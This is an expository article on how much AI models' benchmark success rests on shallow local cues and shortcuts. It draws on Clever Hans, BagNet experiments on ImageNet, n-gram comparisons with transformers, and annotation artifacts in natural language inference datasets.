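# How much of a capable AI model's competence rests on shallow local cues

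## Local cues, shortcuts and benchmark scores

An AI model can score well on a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Often it does so by using a local cue, which is a feature it can read from a small part of the input, such as a patch of fur in a photograph or the word "not" in a sentence, without relating that part to the rest. Researchers in computer vision and language processing have run many experiments to find out how much of capable models' competence rests on such cues. The problem is older than computers, and the standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unintentional movements.

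Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. By 1904 Hans was answering questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping a hoof. He did this for strangers even when von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined the performances and found no tricks. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran a longer series of experiments in October and November, and published them in German in 1907.

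In the main experiment, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them and varied whether the questioner knew what was on the card. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911, English edition) reports that Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when the questioner did not. In another test, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when the questioner was in view and 6% otherwise.

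The signal was a head movement. Questioners leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, which set Hans tapping, and at the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, which made him stop. Once Pfungst had worked this out, he could make Hans tap any number he liked. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

All the earlier evidence had consisted of correct answers. More correct answers, even in front of more distinguished observers, would not have shown whether the horse was calculating or watching people's heads, because either method would produce the same number of taps as long as the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst designed tests in which the two methods would produce different numbers.

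Machine-learning researchers use the horse's name, Clever Hans, for the same fault in software. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that could identify horses almost perfectly. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), it could do so because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. The fault also has other names. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) brings together several lines of research that developed under separate labels, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats Clever Hans behaviour as reliance on a shortcut.

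### Why the usual test misses the problem

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule, used to compare systems on equal terms. Developers train a machine-learning system on a training set of worked examples, then score it on a test set of different items. They usually make both sets by randomly splitting one large pool.

Splitting a pool of examples randomly into training and test sets exposes a system that has only stored its training examples, since the stored answers don't help on new items, but it doesn't reveal reliance on a pattern that runs through the whole pool. If most of the cows in the pool stand on grass, most of the cows in the test set will too, and a rule that detects grass will appear to detect cows.

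In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. It had learned to classify the objects by position and ignore their appearance. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the same layout could not show which rule the network had learned. Finding out required a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

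### ImageNet and natural language inference

Two tasks recur throughout the research. The first, ImageNet classification, is to name the object in a photograph. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. Each image has a single label even if it shows several things, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple may be labelled only "strawberry". The competition therefore allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the five guesses, while top-1 accuracy counts only the model's most confident guess. Blind guessing would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5% and a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%.

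The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge was 28.2% in 2010 and 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network first won. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives 2.25% for 2017, against about 5% for a person. Like Hans's correct answers in 1904, those scores are real but don't show how the answers were reached. About an eighth of the categories are dog breeds, and people presumably also rely a good deal on coat and colouring to tell those apart.

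The language task is natural language inference (NLI). A model reads a first sentence, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, put the question as what a human would conclude about the hypothesis, given the premise: that it is true (entailment), that it is false (contradiction), or neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers this example:

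- Premise: "Two dogs are running through a field."
- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Their dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. The premises are photo captions, and for each caption a worker wrote one hypothesis per label, which keeps the labels balanced, so random guessing is right one time in three. Writing hypotheses to fit a label also encourages habits. Denying something is an easy way to write a false sentence, so a word like "not" or "never" becomes a hint that the answer is "contradiction". An annotation artifact is a regularity like this one, which a dataset's writers leave in by accident and which gives away the answer. Hypothesis-only classifiers, which never see the premise, rely on these artifacts.

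Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption appeared in both the training set and the test set, so a model can't recognise a test premise it has seen in training. The writers' habits still appear in both sets, because the hypotheses were all produced by the same procedure. MNLI, a later dataset, takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken English, but *Lost in Inference* (2024) notes that its collection procedure was similar.

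### The models in plain words

Many of the image experiments use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier layers, so they respond to combinations of patterns. A unit's receptive field is the area of the original image that can affect it. This area is a few pixels wide in the first layer and grows with depth, until it covers most or all of the image in the last layers of an ordinary network. Designers can also limit it to a small patch, as they did in BagNets.

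Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network would not have learned the position rule in the stars-and-moons pictures, because its filters treat every position alike. A network's design therefore prevents it from learning some shortcuts but not others.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or square patches of an image. In every layer, including the first, each piece can draw on information from other pieces, however far away, though in most text-generating models only from those that come before it. But a transformer can ignore information that is available to it. For example, given a full premise and hypothesis, it can still answer from the hypothesis alone.

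Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large general collection of data and training it further on examples of one task. This is an obvious stage at which a model could learn the quirks of a particular dataset. People now often give large language models the task as a written instruction, without fine-tuning, and experimenters have had to check separately whether these models exploit the same quirks.

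### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They contrast it with the intended solution, which is the one the test's designers had in mind and which keeps working when conditions change. They admit that what counts as the intended solution depends on the observer. In the star pictures, for example, shape is the proper feature only because people expect it to be.

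In one of their cases, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so recognising the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well at the familiar ones.

A local cue is not the same as a shortcut, and either can occur without the other. Counting white pixels is a shortcut even though it uses the whole picture. Fur is a local cue, but it is also part of what a cat looks like, so a rule that identifies cats by their fur fails only when a picture has one without the other, as in a photograph of a fur coat.

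Memorising differs from using shortcuts. A model that has only stored its training examples fails on any new item, so an ordinary test exposes it. But if a language model's training text, scraped from the web, included the test, the model can score well by recall, and its high score looks the same as one earned by a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, compared what each explanation predicts when a model succeeds on damaged test items. If the model relies on recall, it should do better on items that were in its training data. If it relies on shortcuts, it should do better on items that contain a cue, whether or not they were in its training data, and should lose that advantage when the cue words are removed. They also wrote 368 new items that could not have been in any of their models' training data. The models still did better on the items with cues,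 which recall could not explain.

A model that relies on a shortcut makes errors an experimenter can predict, because they occur where the cue points to the wrong answer. Random errors, such as those caused by mislabeled test images, don't follow this pattern. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels. Such mistakes slightly lower every system's score but are not evidence of how any of the systems works.

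### Sufficiency, reliance and doing without

Three questions about a cue are easy to run together:

- Is the cue sufficient for the score? It is if a system with access to nothing else can reach that score.
- Does this model rely on the cue? It does if its answers change or worsen when someone alters or removes the cue.
- Could this model do without the cue? It could if it still solves the task when the cue is absent.

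An invented example shows why answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the others. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each photograph shows a bus or a tram, and half show each. In 90% of the photographs, buses have yellow route signs and trams have blue ones. In the other 10%, the colours are reversed. A program that checks only the sign's colour scores 90%, so the colour is sufficient for that score. Three models also score 90%. An experimenter then covers the signs in one test and swaps their colours in another.

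| Model | Ordinary photographs | Signs covered | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads only the sign | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| B: looks only at the vehicle | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| C: reads the sign if there is one, otherwise looks at the vehicle | 90% | 88% | 10% |

Model A relies on the sign and cannot tell a bus from a tram without it. Model B does not rely on the sign. Model C relies on it as heavily as A does, but can also tell a bus from a tram without it. Someone who ran only the swapping test would conclude that C lacks this ability, while someone who ran only the covering test would conclude that C, like B, does not rely on the sign. Hans the horse was like Model A, and all three answers were the same for him, which is one reason he can mislead as an analogy.

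Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high score from a system that sees only part of the input is a warning that a full model might be ignoring the rest, but doesn't prove that it is. They illustrate this with a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the teacher withholds the information needed to do the task properly, the learner has to use the giveaways. With all the information, the same learner may well learn to do the task properly.

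Model C has a rough real-world counterpart. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote some of their new items to avoid the best-known giveaways, and all eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on those items. On items that contained the giveaways, the same models exploited them once the experimenters had deleted the nouns.

Removing a cue to test whether a model can do without it can introduce a new source of error. Covering a sign in a photograph, for example, adds an odd grey rectangle that may confuse the model. A model that still performs well can therefore manage without the sign, but a collapse in performance is weaker evidence than it seems that the model needed it.

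### Retained performance

To compare models and tests that start from different scores, it helps to have one number for how much survives a change to the input. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

R = 100 × (changed score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

The clean score is the score on the unaltered test, and chance is 1/k for a test with k equally likely answers. On a three-way test such as NLI, chance is 33.3%. If a model scores 90% on the clean items and 67% after the change, then R = 100 × (67 − 33.3) / (90 − 33.3) = 100 × 33.7 / 56.7, or about 59. Dividing 67 by 90 would give 74%, which overstates how much performance the model retains, because random guessing would get 37% by the same calculation.

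An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means a fall to chance. A negative R means the model does worse than guessing, usually because something in the changed items leads it to wrong answers. In the invented example, Model C has an R of 95 with the signs covered and −100 with the colours swapped, so an R describes a model only under a particular change.

A high R also doesn't show what the model's remaining accuracy depends on. The words left after a deletion may contain an annotation artifact or enough of the meaning for a legitimate inference. R is unreliable when the clean score is close to chance, because a difference of a few points then changes it greatly.

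Language models pose a further problem because damaged input can push them towards one answer regardless of the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on MNLI items with the nouns removed. It gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52% on clean input, and its raw accuracy gave an R of only 22. The researchers then corrected for this bias by subtracting from each answer's score its average over all items, which raised R to 49. The bias therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent loss, and the model's scores still contained the information needed to do better.

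## Models that can see only small pieces of the input

Building a model that has access only to local cues is a direct way to find out how well a model can perform with them. The builder doesn't have to guess which cues matter, because the model learns them during training.

### How a BagNet works

Brendel and Bethge (2019) built such a model, BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. The name comes from "bag of words", which represents a document by how often each word occurs, regardless of order. Computer-vision researchers had borrowed the idea by sorting small image fragments into a vocabulary of "visual words" and classifying pictures by the counts. This was among the best methods for large-scale object recognition before deep learning, with a top-5 accuracy of up to 75% on ImageNet.

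A BagNet classifies an image of 224 × 224 pixels in four steps:

1. It takes overlapping square patches of q × q pixels from all over the image.
2. For each patch separately, a neural network computes 2,048 numbers that describe the patch and turns them into a score for each of the 1,000 categories. This score is the class evidence.
3. It averages each category's evidence over all the patches.
4. It converts the averages into probabilities and ranks the categories.

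A BagNet never compares one patch with another, and the average stays the same if the patches change places. It might detect a beak and a webbed foot in a picture, but it can't determine whether they belong to the same bird. It can therefore do no better than chance on visual anagrams, which are pictures of different things built from the same pieces.

The network in the second step is almost the same as ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its three-pixel-wide filters with one-pixel-wide filters, which keeps the receptive field within the chosen patch. They trained versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. A 17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of the image, and a 33-pixel patch about 2.2%.

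BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, the design behind the 2012 winner of the ImageNet challenge. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the PyTorch software library, trained in a similarly simple way, reaches 92.9%. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet design, reports about 93.3% when the network sees ten crops of each image.

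So a system that ignores how the parts of an object fit together can still get most of an ordinary network's score on this benchmark. But BagNet-33 is wrong on 12.4% of images and ResNet-50 on 7.1%, so the restricted model makes about 1.7 times as many mistakes. Top-5 scoring probably also overstates BagNet-33's ability, because a patch of fur may narrow a photograph down to a few dog breeds, and five guesses are often enough to include the right one.

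### Fingers and fish

Because a BagNet's final score is a plain average of its patch scores, Brendel and Bethge could trace exactly how much each patch contributed. Most of the evidence came from the objects themselves, including the eyes and legs of animals. In a picture of a deer, the forest behind it contributed almost nothing to the score.

The researchers also searched the validation images for the patches with the most evidence for each category. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people who photograph a tench have usually just caught it and hold it up as a trophy. Fingers are therefore good evidence for a tench within ImageNet, but they would not help a model recognize a tench under water, and they could mislead it if someone held up a different object in front of a lawn.

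The BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks, which led to milder mistakes, such as confusing flamingos with storks. They identified book jackets by the text on the cover, so they also found evidence for book jackets in T-shirts and websites with writing on them. They misclassified one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like the edge of an apple. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network with 16 layers, also misclassified that photograph.

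BagNet-33 was nearly as accurate when it only counted the patches that looked enough like part of a tench, for example, as when it used each patch's exact score. Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold. At the best thresholds, the model came within 3 to 4 points of its normal top-5 accuracy.

### Do ordinary networks work the same way?

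A BagNet can use only local cues. Brendel and Bethge ran separate comparisons to test whether networks with access to the whole image behave similarly.

Brendel and Bethge first compared the networks' logits, which are a network's scores for the categories before it converts them into probabilities. The correlation between BagNet's logits and VGG-16's was 0.70 with 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. They treat this as only a first hint. Two networks that are both usually right will give high scores to the same categories, however they compute those scores.

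Scrambling the images gives more direct evidence. The researchers used an algorithm that makes a new picture with roughly the same local features as the original but in different places, so that a face might become a jumble of eyes, skin and hair. People find many of these pictures hard to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, a retained performance (R) of about 88, so it evidently did not need the overall layout for most of the images. However, the test was lenient for VGG-16 because the algorithm preserves statistics of a network's own internal features. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNets or for DenseNets, another family of deep networks, so the result covers only the VGG design.

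The third comparison tests whether a network adds up evidence from different places independently, as a BagNet must. Let E(x) be the evidence for a category in image x, and mask several patches that are further apart than the patch size q. For a BagNet, the loss from masking all of them together equals the sum of the losses from masking each one alone:

E(x) − E(x with all patches masked) = Σᵢ [E(x) − E(x with only patch i masked)]

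Suppose a BagNet's evidence for "bicycle" in a photograph is 12, and masking either wheel alone lowers it by 3. Masking both wheels then lowers it by 6. A network that combines the parts might instead lose almost nothing when one wheel is masked, because the frame and the other wheel are enough to identify the bicycle, but lose 8 when both are masked. A BagNet would also find more evidence for "bicycle" in a picture of five loose wheels than in an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

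Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which masks about a quarter of the image. They calculated both sides of the equation for many images and measured the correlation between the two. In VGG-16, there was little interaction between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions grew in deeper and more accurate networks, which limits how far the comparison with BagNets extends.

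A masking test showed the same trend. The researchers covered the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 found most informative, about an eighth of the image, and the average probability that other networks gave their original answer fell to 15% in VGG-16, 26% in ResNet-50 and 37% in ResNet-152. Masking these squares reduced confidence more than masking those chosen by four standard methods that had full access to the networks under test. All the networks therefore relied on some of the same regions as BagNet, but the deeper ones coped better without them. Relying on the same regions doesn't necessarily mean using the same strategy, since a network that recognised whole shapes would presumably also lose confidence if someone covered the object.

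Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on the older bag-of-features methods mostly through better tuning rather than a qualitatively different strategy. Their results support this fairly well for VGG-16 and less well for the networks that outperformed it.

### Scrambling features inside a network

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested whether networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts. They trained a BagNet-like base network with a small receptive field, froze it, and fed its output into a second network that could combine features from across the image. In one version the second network received the features in their proper places, and in another a fixed shuffle moved them around. If arrangement carries no useful information, the shuffle should make no difference.

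Adding the second network improved accuracy a great deal on texture-free line drawings of 125 kinds of object, but only a little on two sets of photographs, ImageNet and a set showing 50 kinds of animal. Shuffling the features during training removed much of the gain on the drawings for the smallest receptive fields, and all of the gain on the photographs.

Categories within ImageNet also differed widely. The researchers took a base network limited to 11-pixel patches, shuffled the features at test time and measured how much of its score each category kept. The share ranged from 5% to 91%. Zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected. A single ImageNet accuracy figure averages over categories that a network recognises in different ways.

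This is evidence that convolutional networks can use spatial relations, but not that they recognise whole shapes. Even on the drawings, enlarging the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, or 4 to 5% of the image, made little difference, and Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks captured an object's overall form. They suggest that training favours the easiest features that solve the task, and that networks learn larger features only when the task requires them.

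### Predicting text from the last few words

The closest equivalent of a BagNet for language is much older. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. It does so purely by counting:

P(next word | last n − 1 words) = (times those words occur followed by the next word) / (times those words occur)

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses the example "London is the biggest city in". A person would expect "England" or "the UK" to follow. A 3-gram model uses only the last two words, "city in", to predict the next one. Suppose those two words occur 1,000 times in its training text, followed by "France" 60 times and by "England" 40 times. The model then gives "France" a probability of 6% and "England" 4%, and "London" has no effect on the prediction.

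A 7-gram model would cover the whole phrase, but most phrases of that length never occur in the training text, so the model has no counts for them. The usual remedy is backoff, in which the model drops the earliest word, then the next, until it finds a match. Before recent engineering advances, n was rarely more than 5.

Transformer language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and can draw on thousands of earlier tokens. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often a simple counting rule would give the same prediction. The rules were more flexible than ordinary n-grams because each token in the context could be kept, dropped or replaced by a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase in the training text, and another counts what followed any phrase of the form "the ___ dog".

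For every token, Nguyen compared the transformer's output with up to 378 rules, each using at most seven tokens of context, and picked the closest. The chosen rule had the same top prediction as the transformer 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. However, this procedure needs the transformer's output to choose a rule. A single fixed rule, backoff from seven tokens, matched the transformer only 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia.

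Nguyen acknowledges that a large enough set of rules could match anything, since a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary would always include the right word. Nguyen therefore also compared the full probability distributions, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the richer rules were not just matching the top word by luck. Nguyen still calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they give no way to predict which rule will fit next. The transformers were also small, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

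### Counting over trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on n. It indexed 5 trillion tokens of text so that a computer can look up a phrase of any length in a fraction of a second. The model finds the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the index, then predicts whatever followed it there.

The accuracy test used a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, which excluded documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The model correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data. When it could match at least 15 preceding tokens, its accuracy was above 75%. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, such as the "College" in "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts.

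That is a lot of correct predictions for a system that only looks up text. The lookup model was right more than 20% of the time even on tokens to which Llama-2, a neural language model with up to 70 billion parameters, gave a very low probability. If Llama-2 had been doing the same kind of lookup, it should have missed fewer of these tokens.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what language models can do, but later studies have measured how a model's resemblance to n-grams changes with its size. Several used Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes trained on the same text. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) found that the correlation with 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion.

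Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training. They tried to predict the probability each model gave to a word from three simple quantities: how common the word is, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. Early in training, these quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variation. The figure then fell, most of all in the largest models, which were also starting to do better on benchmarks. Even in a model with 12 billion parameters, it stayed above 50%. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because common words are more likely to come next and any good predictor will reflect that.

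In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared Pythia models with counts of what had followed the entire context in the training text, and found that agreement generally increased with size. This is compatible with the opposite trend for shorter contexts, since a larger model can move away from what usually follows the last four words and towards what followed the whole passage. In a sample balanced across passage lengths and frequencies, the match was almost perfect for 20% of passages, but many others showed large differences. Counts also cannot predict what follows a passage that never occurred in training, whereas language models can continue a pattern they find within a new passage.

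Another approach is to shorten the text given to a capable model. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only the most recent tokens of a passage. In passages of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75 to 80% of the predictions. That figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with suitable context, which leaves out many of the hard cases. Also, 96 tokens is several sentences and can hold a good deal of grammar and meaning, so this is a much weaker restriction than in a 5-gram model.

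Most tokens are easy to predict, such as those that finish a word or a set phrase. A model can therefore score well on average across all tokens even if it fails whenever the answer depends on something from pages earlier.

### The same score by different means

A model restricted to small pieces of the input can show that those pieces are enough to reach a given score. BagNet-33 reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet using only local features, so a score at that level is no evidence that a network can recognise an object by the arrangement of its parts. Brendel and Bethge propose using BagNets on new tasks to measure the score that can be reached at each patch size. The result is a lower bound on what patches of that size allow, since a better model might score higher with the same patches.

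Even if a model that sees only small pieces of the input matches an unrestricted model's score, the two may rely on different cues. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example, using 719 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient and offers five possible diagnoses. In one, a woman has double vision and a drooping eyelid, and the answer is myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

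Their method used GPT-4o to pull five short clinical phrases out of each question, then counted how often each phrase appeared near each diagnosis in a large body of text. Leaving out a small constant that prevents logarithms of zero, the score for diagnosis d given k phrases x₁ to xₖ is:

S(d) = Σᵢ log C(d, xᵢ) − (k − 1) log C(d)

Here C(d, xᵢ) is the number of times the diagnosis and the phrase occur within 1,000 tokens of each other, and C(d) is the total number of times the diagnosis occurs. The second term keeps common diagnoses from ranking first just because writers mention them often. The formula treats each symptom as a separate clue, regardless of how the symptoms relate to one another, much as a BagNet treats patches.

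This counting method got 46.7% of the questions right, where guessing would get 20%. OLMo 7B, a language model trained on the same text that supplied the counts, got 44.1%. Despite the similar scores, OLMo doesn't seem to have been just counting clues, because the two were both right on only 24.8% of the questions. That overlap would have been 20.6% if their successes were unrelated, and close to 44% if OLMo had used the same counts in the same way. The counting method correctly answered 39% of the questions that OLMo missed.

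## Language tests with part of the text removed

Researchers can delete part of each item in an ordinary test, rather than build a restricted model, and see how much of the score remains. In a partial-input test, they remove a part that a person would need, such as the premise in natural language inference (NLI) or the question in a multiple-choice exam. If they train a new model on the incomplete items, its score shows how well the remaining text predicts the answers. Testing a model that normally receives complete items shows only how well that model can use the remaining text, which may underestimate how predictable the answers are.

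### How crowd workers gave away the answers

Paid online workers wrote SNLI's hypotheses, with one true, one possibly true and one false sentence for each photo caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on these sentences without the captions, based only on which words and pairs of adjacent words each sentence contained. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, it labelled 52 to 54% correctly, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

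It could do this because the workers had quick ways of producing each kind of sentence. One caption reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the true sentence, the worker made the details vaguer: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the possibly true one, the worker added a motive that no photograph could confirm, saying that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family. For the false one, the worker wrote a denial: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

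Denials often contain "not" or "never", while vaguer or embellished captions seldom do, so these words signal contradiction. This pattern comes from how people write when given such a task and has little to do with logic, since "Nobody is outside" would usually have been true if the captions had described empty streets.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, looked for such giveaway words by calculating how often each word w came with each label l:

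p(l | w) = (times w occurs in hypotheses labelled l) / (times w occurs)

In their SNLI counts, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping". Most of the captions describe people doing something they couldn't do while asleep. "Cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

The instructions to workers may have caused some of these habits. In their example about two dogs in a field, the true sentence used "animal" and "outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment in the finished dataset. The possibly true sentence ended with "to catch a stick", and clauses that state a purpose became a sign of neutral. Neutral hypotheses also tend to be longer, so length is another clue. No single word accounts for most of the effect, since even the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each appear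 in at most 3.2% of the contradictions.

Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets, and on six of them it beat always guessing the most common label. The gains were largest on SNLI, where it got 69% of the labels right, and on MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses to fit a label. It also did well on some of the others, for different reasons. In one dataset, a program had made some of the false items by replacing a word with a bad paraphrase, which left sentences like "That is the way the system creations", and the network could apparently spot these by their grammar.

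In another dataset, the network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". It needed no premise because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish such cases from giveaway words, since knowing facts about the world is part of understanding language. A high score without the premise can therefore come from an annotation artifact or from ordinary knowledge.

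Replacing the crowd workers with language models made the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were right 86 to 96% of the time when models had written them, compared with 72% when people had. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly to contradict captions about people on dry land.

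### Do models trained on these datasets ignore the premise?

These classifiers score fairly high using only the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues then tested whether ordinary NLI models, which see both sentences, rely on the same clues. They called a test item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the figures were 88% and 64%.

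Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The gap is evidence of some reliance, but 72.7% is a good score on items chosen because the clues lead to the wrong label. A model that followed the same clues as the classifier would get almost all of these items wrong. The hard items may also be harder for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this more directly by making the premise and the artifacts in the hypothesis point to different labels. They fine-tuned two copies of RoBERTa, a mid-sized transformer, on SNLI. The copy given only hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for the copy given both sentences. They then took 300 test items that the hypothesis-only copy or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged.

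For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally came with a contradictory caption about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that had learned to label this hypothesis a contradiction regardless of the premise would now be wrong.

The full RoBERTa mostly followed the premise, getting about 73% of the rewritten items right, while a word-counting model that also saw both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa's accuracy was 76 to 90% on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% on items changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger's summary of the results as consistently above 70% leaves out this exception. Each kind had only 50 items, so the exact figures are rough, but 42% is too low to put down to chance. Hypotheses that the workers wrote as neutral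 tend to contain an extra detail, such as a motive, and RoBERTa often seems to have kept treating that detail as unsupported even after the new premise confirmed it.

RoBERTa learned to use the premise even though its training dataset was full of artifacts, but the artifacts still biased it towards wrong answers in some cases.

### Clues that the test can't find

A low score on a partial-input test is also easy to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this with a doctored version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

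| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so it doesn't help a model that sees only one of the sentences predict the label. The dataset would therefore pass both a hypothesis-only and a premise-only test. But a model that sees both sentences can simply look up the label in the table and get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

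Feng and colleagues then found a milder case in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to about 15% of the items it had previously missed. In one of those items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly predicted "contradiction", presumably because people near a camera in captions are usually smiling at it. They count this as an artifact, since a person would not accept "camera" as a reason to say that the boy isn't crying.

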